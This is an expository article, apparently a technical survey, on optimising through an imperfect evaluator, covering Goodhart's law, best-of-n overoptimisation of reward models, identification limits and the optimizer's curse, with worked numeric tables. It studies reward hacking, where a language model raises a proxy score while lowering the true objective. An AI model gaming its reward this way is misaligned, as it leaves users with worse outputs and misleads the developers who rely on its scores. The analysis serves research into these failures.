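# Optimising for a true objective through an imperfect or black-box evaluator

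## A true objective and a score that only approximates it

People often choose by a score that only approximates what they care about. A university that wants able students admits them by exam marks. A company that wants its chatbot to give helpful and honest answers trains it on the output of a program that predicts which answers people will like. In both cases, the options that score highest may not be the best ones. Economists were writing about this problem in the 1970s, and machine learning has made it more serious because a computer can search through far more options than an admissions office can. When does a search for high scores find good options rather than ones that merely score well?

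### The pieces of the problem

Let U be the true objective, a function that gives each option y a number U(y) for how good the option really is. The optimiser, meaning whoever or whatever does the searching, cannot look up U(y). It can look up E(y), the score given by a second function, the evaluator E. E is also called a proxy when people use its score as the target in place of U, and machine-learning papers often call E the "proxy reward" and U the "gold reward". The difference E(y) − U(y) is the discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same word in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and prove that the effect of selection on the true objective depends critically on how the discrepancy behaves at its extremes.

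Writing U as a single number is an idealisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, lists "we don't know what we want" among the main problems. The mathematics below assumes there is a fact about which option is better, even if nobody can state it.

The base distribution, written π₀, gives the probability of each option before any selection by score. For a chatbot, it might be the untuned model's distribution over answers. The simplest way to select with an evaluator is best-of-n, which draws n options independently from π₀, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no selection when n = 1, and selection gets stronger as n increases.

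Optimisation pressure is how far selection has moved the chosen options away from π₀. If π is the distribution of options after selection, two common measures of that distance are

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/π₀(y) )

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, and the chi-squared divergence both start from the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), which is how many times likelier selection has made an option. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. An option that has become 50 times likelier enters the KL average as about 3.9 and the chi-squared average as 50, so chi-squared is much more sensitive to a search that finds a rare option.

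Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that for best-of-n, under mild conditions, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n and the chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). At n = 1,000 these bounds are about 5.9 nats and about 499. The KL bound grows like ln n, and the chi-squared bound like n/2. Earlier papers had treated the KL bound as an exact value, which Mroueh shows is correct when scores are continuous and no two options have the same score. When there are only a few possible options, the true KL levels off as n grows while the formula keeps increasing, as numerical examples in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) illustrate.

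KL is a convenient measure of optimisation within one search method, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step toward higher scores, increases KL far more than best-of-n does for the same progress. They also point out that a model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds KL without changing E or U, and that a small, well-aimed change can matter a lot while adding little KL.

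### What can be wrong with the score, and how much of it the optimiser can see

An evaluator may contain random error, so that E is U plus noise, as when two graders mark the same essay a few points apart. It may also have a systematic bias. A bias that favours some options over others can mislead a search, but one that lifts every score by the same amount does no harm because it leaves the order of the options unchanged. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) mentions wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, a bias that appears only at the extreme. An evaluator may omit features, for instance by checking whether an answer is fluent but not whether it is true. It may also be open to manipulation, meaning that someone can raise the score without achieving anything of value, as when a teacher simply alters the grades.

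Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by how the link between goal and measure breaks. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. In the extremal kind, selection reaches options so unusual that the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds, and a bias or omission that didn't matter among ordinary options starts to matter. In the causal kind, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link, as with the altered grades. In the adversarial kind, someone else with different aims exploits the measure. One evaluator can fail in all four ways at once.

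Optimisers also differ in their access to the evaluator. With black-box access, an optimiser can submit any option and read its score, but can't see how the score is produced. Best-of-n can work with even less access, because n − 1 comparisons of which of two options scores higher are enough to find the top one. Such comparisons don't give an absolute level, however. This is why reward models, which are evaluators that a computer learns from data, usually people's judgements about which of two outputs is better, have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues had to recentre theirs before they could compare them. A more restricted optimiser has only a fixed file of past scores and must guess the score of any option not in the file. An optimiser with the evaluator's full code can work out what raises the score and build an option to match, so it can easily find flaws that would very rarely turn up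 in draws from π₀.

### Goodhart's law, misspecification and hacking

The best-known statement of the danger comes from a paper on British monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published with the papers from its July 1975 conference in Sydney. The British authorities had adopted a new approach in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), a reprint of the paper in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Manheim and Garrabrant quote the 1975 form of Goodhart's law, under which any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart later called it "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*.

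The version most people know came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording is punchier but less careful than Goodhart's. He wrote of a tendency, and of a regularity put under pressure, which allows that a little pressure may do little damage. Neither version specifies how much pressure is too much, or distinguishes between what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak and strong laws. In the weak case, further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, and in the strong case it is harmful.

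In machine learning, reward misspecification means that the score used in training differs from the true objective. It is a property of the score and exists whether or not anyone optimises for that score. Even a badly misspecified score can be harmless if it is never optimised. Reward hacking occurs when an optimiser gets a higher score in a way that lowers the true objective or fails to serve it, though formal definitions differ in how they make this precise. *Embedded Agency* connects the two by describing Goodhart's law as an effect that amplifies misspecification.

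### Three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible outputs for a prompt. U is the probability that an output is acceptable. The evaluator's score is E = 0.6U + 0.4s, where s is an irrelevant feature that the training data happened to favour. The values of s for the three outputs are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0.

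| | Base probability | True value U | Score E | Discrepancy E − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Output 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Output 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

The evaluator correctly ranks output 1 above output 2, which is the common comparison. But it gives the highest score, by 0.02, to the third output, which is the worst and appears once in fifty draws.

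Gans uses these numbers to study a different kind of search, but the result of best-of-n follows from them directly. Output 3 wins whenever it appears at least once among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Output 2 wins only if every draw is output 2, with probability 0.49ⁿ. Output 1 wins in all other cases, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Weighting the three true values by these probabilities gives

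expected U = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| n | Chance that output 3 wins | Expected score | Expected true value | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.587 | 0.808 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.149 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 19 | 0.319 | 0.626 | 0.741 | 1.11 | 5.03 |
| 100 | 0.867 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 3.10 | 36.7 |
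| no limit | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 | 49 |

Selection helps a good deal at first. The true value peaks at n = 4, but from n = 19 onward it is lower than for a single draw. The term 0.49ⁿ, which is the risk of being stuck with output 2, shrinks very fast and is down to 0.3% by n = 8, while the term 0.98ⁿ shrinks slowly. The first few draws therefore mostly protect against a mediocre output, and later draws do little except add chances of drawing output 3. The score is misspecified in the same way in every row of the table, but the search runs into the error more often as n grows.

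Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. Their "hacking threshold" is the point past which more selection lowers the true reward while the score keeps rising; here it is n = 4. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in models that choose actions from images and instructions, the top-scoring candidate is also overrated more often as n grows.

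Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-n and some related methods, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. They allow any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose four outputs, in rising order of score, have base probabilities 0.4, 0.59, 0.0099 and 0.0001 and true values 1, 0, 1 and 0. The expected true value under best-of-n is 0.41 at n = 1, 0.09 at n = 10, 0.90 at n = 1,000 and practically zero at n = 100,000, so it turns twice. The one-turn result for best-of-n does hold if the true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does in Gans's example (0.6, 0.9, 0.4). But that is an assumption about U, and a fall in expected true value between n = 1 and n = 10 is not enough on its own to conclude that more search is hopeless.

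The shape also depends on the method of search. Gans's calculation concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to score well on a reward model and penalise it for moving away from π₀ in KL divergence. The ideal solution multiplies each base probability by exp(E/λ) and rescales, where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. On the three outputs, this method peaks at about 0.862 near λ = 0.034, somewhat higher than best-of-n's peak, and drops below the starting value of 0.743 only when λ falls below about 0.008. It does better because it responds to the size of a lead, and output 3 leads by only 0.02. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a lead of 0.02 has the same effect as a lead of 20. As optimisation increases without limit, both methods approach 0.4.

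An optimiser with black-box access could fill in every column of the second table except true value, by counting how often each output comes up, reading off the scores and computing both divergences. If output 3 had a true value of 0.95 instead of 0.4, true value would rise with every additional draw, but the other columns would stay the same. A good record on ordinary outputs isn't enough to distinguish the two cases either. Under the base distribution, E and U in Gans's example have a correlation of about 0.88, because output 3 is too rare to lower it much. The optimiser needs to know something more about E to work out where it is on such a curve, and the question is which facts, short of knowing U, would be enough.

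## What queries and past data reveal about an unknown objective

An optimiser that can read only scores can't tell whether output 3 in Gans's example is worth 0.4 or 0.95. The same problem arises whenever at least two true objectives, U and U′, are compatible with the evaluator E. The optimiser's choices depend on its initial assumptions, the values of E it observes, and perhaps chance. None of these depends on which objective is true, so the optimiser picks each option with the same probability in both cases. If the options that are good under U are bad under U′, it does badly in at least one of them. More queries don't help, and neither does reading the evaluator's code, because both reveal only E. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this for agents with a corrupted reward signal in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017).

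How much the optimiser can lose depends on how much the compatible objectives disagree. In the two cases above, output 1 is worth 0.9, while output 3 is worth either 0.4 or 0.95. An optimiser that knew these were the only two possibilities could choose output 1 and lose at most 0.05, whereas choosing output 3 could lose 0.5. But if one of two outputs is worth 1 and the other 0, and nothing in E indicates which is which, every strategy has an expected loss of at least one half in at least one of the two cases.

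So a guarantee needs an assumption linking E to U, and that assumption must rule out enough objectives for some single option to be good under all the rest. The argument doesn't show that evaluators are useless. In practice its second premise often fails, since people usually see more than the score, such as how a few past choices turned out. Those observations are evidence about U, and they can rule out objectives as an assumption would.

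### No free lunch

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem in this connection, but it concerns a different problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of options, a finite set of possible values, and every function f from the options to the values. A search algorithm is a rule that takes the options queried so far, with their values, and picks a new option to query. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any sequence d of m observed values, they prove that

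Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all functions f. Averaged over every possible function, all algorithms are equally likely to see any given sequence of values, so they perform equally well on any measure that depends only on those values.

Suppose there are three options, each with a value of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. If the first query returns 1, four functions remain. At each of the two unqueried options, exactly half of those four have the value 1, so neither option is a better place to look next. The same is true at every step and in larger sets, because in a uniform average over all functions the values already seen carry no information about the others. So an algorithm that climbs toward higher values finds the maximum no faster, on average, than one that climbs down.

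The theorem doesn't imply that all algorithms are equally good on real problems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that the uniform average is a tool for proofs, not a description of the real world. How well an algorithm does depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it meets. He also warns that the fact that real problems aren't uniformly distributed doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm. Later work limits where the theorem applies. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such results under arbitrary distributions of functions, and concludes that one can't expect those conditions to hold. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that when the options are real numbers, the No Free Lunch property holds only in a few extreme cases.

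The theorem also involves only one function. The algorithm reads values of f and is judged by those same values, so the theorem describes how hard it is to find high scores. The identification problem remains even when every score is known. A similar average does apply to the link between E and U, however. If every U were equally likely whatever E was, the option with the highest score would have the same expected true value as the one with the lowest.

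### When the ranking is enough

The simplest useful link between E and U is that they rank the options in the same order. If E = g(U) for some strictly increasing function g, the highest-scoring option is also the best one, however distorted the scores are. A search that only compares scores, such as best-of-n, would make the same choices if every score were cubed. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on how far apart the scores are, because it weights each output by exp(E/λ). Doubling every score therefore strengthens the optimisation as much as halving λ would.

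When the order is only roughly right, a short calculation limits the damage. Let y\* be the best option, ŷ the highest-scoring one, and D = E − U the discrepancy. Then

U(y\*) − U(ŷ) = [D(ŷ) − D(y\*)] − [E(ŷ) − E(y\*)]

The second bracket can't be negative, because ŷ has the highest score. So if every discrepancy lies between −δ and δ, the regret is at most 2δ. In Gans's example, the first bracket is 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52 and the second is 0.02, which gives the regret of 0.50 from choosing output 3. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses a similar argument for reward models whose scores contain an unknown offset that varies between prompts. The offset cancels because it shifts the scores of all candidate answers to a prompt equally, and the largest estimation error among the candidates limits the regret.

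An evaluator that ranks outputs correctly can still lead an optimiser to choose wrongly between gambles. Suppose the optimiser must choose between output 2 for certain and a coin toss between outputs 1 and 3. The coin toss is better, with an average true value of 0.65 against 0.6 for output 2. An evaluator that scored outputs 1, 2 and 3 at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 would rank them correctly, but it would score output 2 above the coin toss, at 0.8 against an average of 0.65. To get every such choice right, the evaluator E must equal the true objective U up to an added constant and a positive multiplier.

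The size of an improvement matters for language models because a developer picks one model to answer many different prompts. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum (2025), *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and model B is better on two other prompts by 0.2 each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but model A is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm that receives only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always select the most preferred model available. The proof is an identification argument, since different preferences over models can produce the same comparisons.

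Developers usually try to recover the missing information from how often people pick one answer over another. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the log-odds of picking an answer equal its advantage in value. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would pick an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, just as nearly everyone would pick accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, though the medical choice matters more. They instead asked people how much they would pay for the better answer, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with a squared error 56% smaller than that of a model trained on comparisons alone. The test favours the model trained on amounts, because it trained on the kind of data it had to predict, but the result does suggest that the amounts contain more than noise. Their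 guarantee that such data lead to the best model assumes that the data are unlimited and that money measures value correctly.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much value can be lost when the rankings are unlimited and free of error. They treat training as a choice among strategies that a model already has. The model can't tell every query apart, so it must sometimes use one strategy for several queries. The values below fit a small example from the paper, with three queries that the model can't tell apart. Strategy C appears twice, with two possible sets of true values.

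| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy C, if good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Strategy C, if poor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

C comes second on every query in both cases, so the rankings are identical, but C is the best strategy in one case and the worst in the other. The Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, picks A in both cases. Earlier work had shown this rule to be equivalent to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any starting model and any algorithm that uses only rankings, there is a true objective on which the result is worse than the best available model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The loss occurs because the model has to use the same strategy on different queries.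 A model that could distinguish all three queries would use the top-ranked strategy on each and get the full 3 points.

### Errors that repeated queries cannot remove

If an evaluator adds fresh random noise each time, an optimiser can reduce the error by submitting the same option many times and averaging the scores. The average of 100 independent readings typically has a tenth of the error of one. But most of the errors described in the previous section are fixed for each option, so averaging doesn't reduce them. The evaluator in Gans's example gives output 3 a score of 0.64 every time.

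When there are too many options to score them all, small fixed errors in the scores can make the highest-scoring option practically impossible to find. The calculation above shows that this option is nearly the best if the error is small everywhere, but that helps only an optimiser who can find it. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (Hassidim and Singer, 2016) proves that this difficulty arises in a class of problems that are otherwise fairly easy. The task is to choose at most k out of n items to maximise a monotone submodular function U, which means that adding an item never lowers U and adds no more to a larger collection than to a smaller one contained in it. Choosing where to put sensors is a typical case, because a new sensor adds less if others already cover much of the same area. With exact values, a greedy search that keeps adding the item with the largest gain reaches at least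 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

Now suppose the optimiser sees only an evaluator with (1 − ε)U(S) ≤ E(S) ≤ (1 + ε)U(S) for every set S. Hassidim and Singer hide a random set X of especially valuable items. Each item belongs to X with probability n^(−1/2+δ), where δ is a constant below one half, and the limit k is n^(1/2+δ), about the expected size of X. They define two functions. Leaving out a cap that only serves to give the empty set a value of zero, these are

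f₁(S) = √n · |S ∩ X| + n^(1/2+δ)/ε

f₂(S) = n^δ · |S| + n^(1/2+δ)/ε

Under f₁ only items in X add value, and they add a lot, while under f₂ every item adds the same small amount. A set chosen without knowledge of X will contain close to its expected share of X, so f₁ and f₂ are nearly equal on it. The large constant at the end keeps the relative difference small even for small sets, where chance matters more. Let U be f₁, and let the evaluator return f₂(S) whenever that is within the permitted error of f₁(S), and f₁(S) otherwise. This evaluator satisfies the accuracy condition by construction, yet almost every query returns f₂(S), which doesn't depend on X.

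Suppose n = 100 million, δ = 1/4 and ε = 0.1, so that every score is within 10% of the truth. X then has about a million items, and k is a million. A set of a million items chosen blindly contains about 10,000 items from X and is worth 110 million, while X is worth about 10 billion, roughly ninety times as much. A blind query has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing a difference between the two functions, and that chance shrinks exponentially as n grows. Hassidim and Singer conclude that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee more than a fraction of order n^(−1/2+δ) of the best value unless it makes exponentially many queries.

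An optimiser with unlimited time could score every permitted set and choose the highest-scoring one. With ε = 0.1, that set would have at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the best value. The evaluator's scores are therefore enough to identify a set this good, but no efficient search can find one.

The result depends on errors arranged in the worst possible way. In a second model, the evaluator multiplies each set's value by a random factor, drawn once and independently for each set. Querying the same set again is still useless because its error is fixed, but an optimiser can average over many similar sets. Hassidim and Singer use this averaging to get arbitrarily close to the 63% guarantee when k is at least 3 and n is large, provided the random factors don't have heavy tails. Some correlation between the errors of very similar sets is also tolerable, but if the errors are correlated with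 value, the guarantee can fail. In their example, one item is worth a huge amount M, every other item is worth 1, and a set is worth as much as its best item. If the evaluator divides the value of every set containing the special item by M, every score is 1, and the optimiser can do no better than guess.

Errors that change from step to step are easier to handle than a constant bias, even when they are frequent and large. In *Stochastic Adaptive Optimization with Unreliable Inputs*, Scheinberg and Xie (2025) study searches that estimate at each step which direction improves the objective. If 5% of a dataset is corrupt and each estimate uses 32 random data points, only about 19% of estimates are free of corruption. They prove that even if more than half of the direction estimates are arbitrarily wrong, a search can still, with high probability, reach a point where the objective is nearly flat.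 This is possible because the search checks proposed steps against estimates of the objective's value, which corruption affects less often. But a flat point needn't be the best one, and these checks don't protect the search from a bias that is the same at every step.

Convex problems, in which the function to be minimised is bowl-shaped, fall in between. In *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, Pasechnyuk-Vilensky, Pavlov and colleagues ask how large fixed errors can be before a search fails. Let the options form a ball of radius R in n dimensions, let the function change by at most M per unit of distance, and let a be the accuracy wanted. Over a wide range, the largest tolerable error is about a²/(√n·MR), up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Efficient methods succeed with errors of about this size, and no efficient method can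 reliably cope with much larger ones. The tolerable error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. For M = R = 1, a = 0.1 and n = 10,000, it is about 0.0001, a thousandth of the accuracy wanted.

### Learning the objective from a fixed file

Often the optimiser can't choose its queries. Instead, it fits an evaluator to past options with known true values, then searches for an option that the evaluator scores highly. Learning theory's standard test for the fitting step is whether a class of functions is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable. This means that a learner can, with high probability, produce a function close to the true one on new examples from the same distribution, and that the number of random examples it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The definition allows the learned function to be badly wrong on rare examples.

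A model that predicts most examples well may still be wrong about the best option. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) studies coverage functions, which give each set of items the total weight of everything those items cover. These functions are easy to learn under a variant of PAC learning that requires predictions to be within a constant factor of the truth on most examples. They are also easy to optimise when the optimiser can choose its queries, because they are monotone submodular and greedy search achieves about 63% of the best value. Yet no algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best value from polynomially many random examples, whatever distribution the examples come from.

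The proof divides the n items into about n^(1/5) groups of k items each, with k about n^(2/5), plus a large remainder of "masking" items. One group is good and the others are bad. A random set of up to about n^(3/5) items typically contains only a few items from any one group, and the functions are designed so that a few good items contribute exactly as much as a few bad ones. A larger random set contains enough masking items to cover everything that the good and bad items would cover, so its value doesn't depend on which group is good either. The value would depend on this only for a set with many items from a single group and few masking items, and such sets hardly ever occur among the examples. It may well be possible to learn from the examples how the items are grouped, but not which group is good, and the k good items together are worth far more than k items from elsewhere.

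Unlike Hassidim and Singer's result, this one holds even for an optimiser with unlimited computing time, because the information it needs is missing from the data. Convex objectives can have the same problem. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a later theorem by Balkanski and Singer on a class of convex functions that is PAC learnable and easy to minimise with queries. No algorithm given only polynomially many examples can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum, which is a very poor guarantee for functions with values between 0 and 1.

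Other classes are easier to optimise from samples. Balkanski and colleagues get near-optimal results for additive functions, where a set is worth the sum of its items, and for unit-demand functions, where it is worth as much as its best item. In the unit-demand case, the samples aren't enough to recover the whole function, which shows that an optimiser can sometimes do well without an evaluator that is accurate everywhere.

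A reward model can likewise be accurate on average and still lead to bad choices. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected error on the test distribution guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are data distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret. In Gans's example, suppose a reward model scores outputs 1 and 2 perfectly but gives output 3 a score of 0.91. Its average absolute error under the base distribution is only 0.02 × 0.51, or about 0.01, yet an unlimited search picks output 3 and loses 0.5. An average error below 0.01 would rule this out, because output 3 can outscore output 1 only if the errors on the two total at least 0.5, and that adds least to the average when it is all on output 3, which makes up a fiftieth of the draws. But if output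 3 appeared once in a million draws, the average error would have to be below 0.0000005, and no ordinary test set would be large enough to confirm that.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a bound on the regret of best-of-n that grows with the largest error the reward model makes on any option. A developer would want to know this largest error, but a low average error on a test set gives little information about it.

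### Accuracy along the optimiser's path

Balkanski and colleagues show that greedy search keeps essentially its full 63% guarantee if the learned function is within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of the truth on every set. With 100 items, this condition allows an error of at most one part in ten thousand on any set. Qian and colleagues consider the condition too strong to hold in practice.

Their alternative is to demand accuracy only where the optimiser looks. Let A be a search algorithm. A class of functions is algorithm-dependent learnable with respect to A if, from polynomially many examples, a learner can with high probability produce an evaluator E such that

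(1 − β)U(x) ≤ E(x) ≤ (1 + β)U(x) for every option x that A visits when it runs on E

where β is below 1. An option counts as visited if A scores it, even if A then rejects it. Greedy search scores every item it might add at every step, so its path includes all of those candidates as well as the sets it builds. The rejected ones matter, because an item that E scores too low can cost the search as much as one that E scores too high.

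For greedy search on monotone submodular functions, Qian and colleagues prove that this condition guarantees a fraction α of the best value, where, with q = (1 − β)/(1 + β),

α = (q/k) · [1 − qᵏ(1 − 1/k)ᵏ] / [1 − q(1 − 1/k)]

With β = 0 this reduces to the usual guarantee for exact values. The formula gives the following for other error levels.

| Error β along the path | Guarantee for k = 10 | Guarantee for k = 100 |
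|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

Errors compound from step to step, so a longer search needs a more accurate evaluator. For a constant error, the guarantee shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. The theorem is therefore consistent with the hidden-set construction, where the evaluator was within 10% everywhere, and so along any path, but k was a million. Qian and colleagues also prove a version for convex problems, in which the search follows gradients (directions of steepest change) and only the gradients along its path need to be accurate.

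The condition applies to an evaluator and a search together, so an evaluator can be good enough for one search and not for another. In Gans's example, the evaluator ranks outputs 1 and 2 correctly but misranks output 3. A best-of-4 search has a 92% chance of missing output 3, so it usually samples only outputs that the evaluator ranks correctly. A best-of-100 search has an 87% chance of finding output 3.

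Qian and colleagues turn the idea into a method for design problems with a fixed file of past results. The method arranges designs from the file into sequences that resemble the path of an improving search, trains a generative model on those sequences, and uses the model to continue them toward higher values. It was tested on five tasks from Design-Bench, a benchmark that includes robot shapes, superconductors and DNA sequences. Its average rank of 3.1 was the best of 25 methods, ahead of the runner-up's 4.8, and it had the highest average score on two of the five tasks. Three earlier methods also did better in almost all cases when they used its sequences, which suggests that the choice of sequences matters.

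These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they might seem. Each method submitted 128 designs, and the benchmark reported the true value of the best one. A method could therefore submit 127 terrible designs without lowering its score, whereas an optimiser that relies on E for its final choice can't use true values to pick its best design. Qian and colleagues call the link between theorem and method "motivational rather than a formal implication", because the method never checks that the accuracy condition holds.

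Someone could check a learned evaluator before relying on the result by running the search on it, which doesn't require U, and then finding the true value of every option the search visited. For greedy search, a complete check takes up to about n × k queries to U, roughly as many as the direct search that the evaluator was meant to replace. That direct search would get its 63% without a learned evaluator.

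A spot check takes fewer measurements. If E is accurate on each of 300 visited options chosen at random, then with 95% confidence it is inaccurate on no more than about 1% of the options visited. But the condition requires E to be accurate on all of them, and a search for high scores tends to pick overrated options, so the inaccurate 1% could easily include the option selected. Measuring that option's true value would show whether it was overrated, but not whether a better option was rejected because its score was too low.

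## How random error in the score behaves under selection

A search for high scores tends to pick overrated options even when the evaluator has no bias. Write the score as E = U + X, where U is the true objective and X is the discrepancy, and suppose X is pure chance, averaging zero for every option. This is the setting of the regressional failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. It is about the most favourable setting in which a score can differ from the true objective, since the evaluator omits nothing and nobody manipulates it. Whether harder selection still improves U depends on how often X takes extreme values and whether X is related to U.

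### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that people who take such scores at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment. As before, let ŷ be the highest-scoring option and y\* the best one. Then

E(ŷ) − U(ŷ) ≥ E(ŷ) − U(y\*) ≥ E(y\*) − U(y\*)

The first inequality holds because y\* is worth at least as much as ŷ, and the second because ŷ scores at least as high as y\*. The last expression is the error on one fixed option, which averages zero. So the winner's score overstates its value on average, unless the same option always wins. The proof does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or on whether the errors are independent.

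The overstatement can be large. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest case, in which every option is worth exactly 0 and the errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of three such options scores 0.85 on average, and the highest-scoring of ten scores 1.54. Choosing that option does no harm here, because all the options are equally good, but anyone who believed its score would be disappointed.

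Real differences between the options weaken the curse. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the overstatement falls to 0.54. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives this figure, replacing the original paper's 0.22, which came from a simulation error. Errors that all the options share also matter less. If a company compares several plans for an oil field using one estimate of how much oil is there, a mistake in that estimate moves all the scores together and favours no plan.

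A second score for the winner, with an independent error, doesn't have this problem, because nobody used it to make the choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this is why people who build prediction models hold back test data. If they use that data to choose between models, the winner's test result becomes inflated too.

### How much of a high score is real

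Smith and Winkler's argument treats the true values as fixed. Working out how far to discount a particular score also requires knowing how much true values vary among the options. Suppose that U and X are independent and Gaussian, both with an average of zero, and let

k = Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(X))

Because X is independent of U, the covariance of U with E is just Var(U), and it follows that the remainder U − kE has zero covariance with E. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score is, which gives

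𝔼[U | E = e] = k·e = e · Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(X))

where 𝔼 denotes an average. When the two variances are equal, k is one half, so half of any score is real and half is luck.

If the true value and the error are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 Gaussian draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 1,000 options scores about 4.6 on average and has an average true value of about 2.3. A perfect evaluator would select an option with an average true value of 3.24, so the error lowers the expected true value of the selected option by about 0.95.

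Choosing the winner is still the right decision, because expected true value rises with the score. The only error is expecting its true value to be 4.6, and multiplying 4.6 by k corrects that. More search also keeps helping, but slowly. Doubling the winner's true value from 2.3 to 4.6 would take more than ten billion draws.

This relies on the error variance being the same for all options. Suppose one option scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 1. With Var(U) = 1, the first has an expected value of 0.75 and the second 1, so the second is the better choice despite its lower score.

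### Where an extreme score comes from

Under the Gaussian formula, a fixed share of every score is real, however high the score. This is a special property of Gaussian tails. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 has a density proportional to exp(−x²/2), so the joint density is proportional to e⁻²⁵ when U and X are both 5, but to e⁻⁵⁰ when one is 10 and the other is 0. A total score of 10 is therefore far more likely to come from two moderately large values than from one very large one, and as the score rises, both U and X tend to rise with it.

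If both densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), they fall much more slowly. For a total of 100, a split of 50 and 50 gives about e⁻¹⁴·¹, while a split of 100 and 0 gives e⁻¹⁰, which is about 60 times as likely. Extreme scores now come from one extreme component and one ordinary one. If errors have the heavier tail, nearly all of the very highest scores belong to ordinary options with huge errors.

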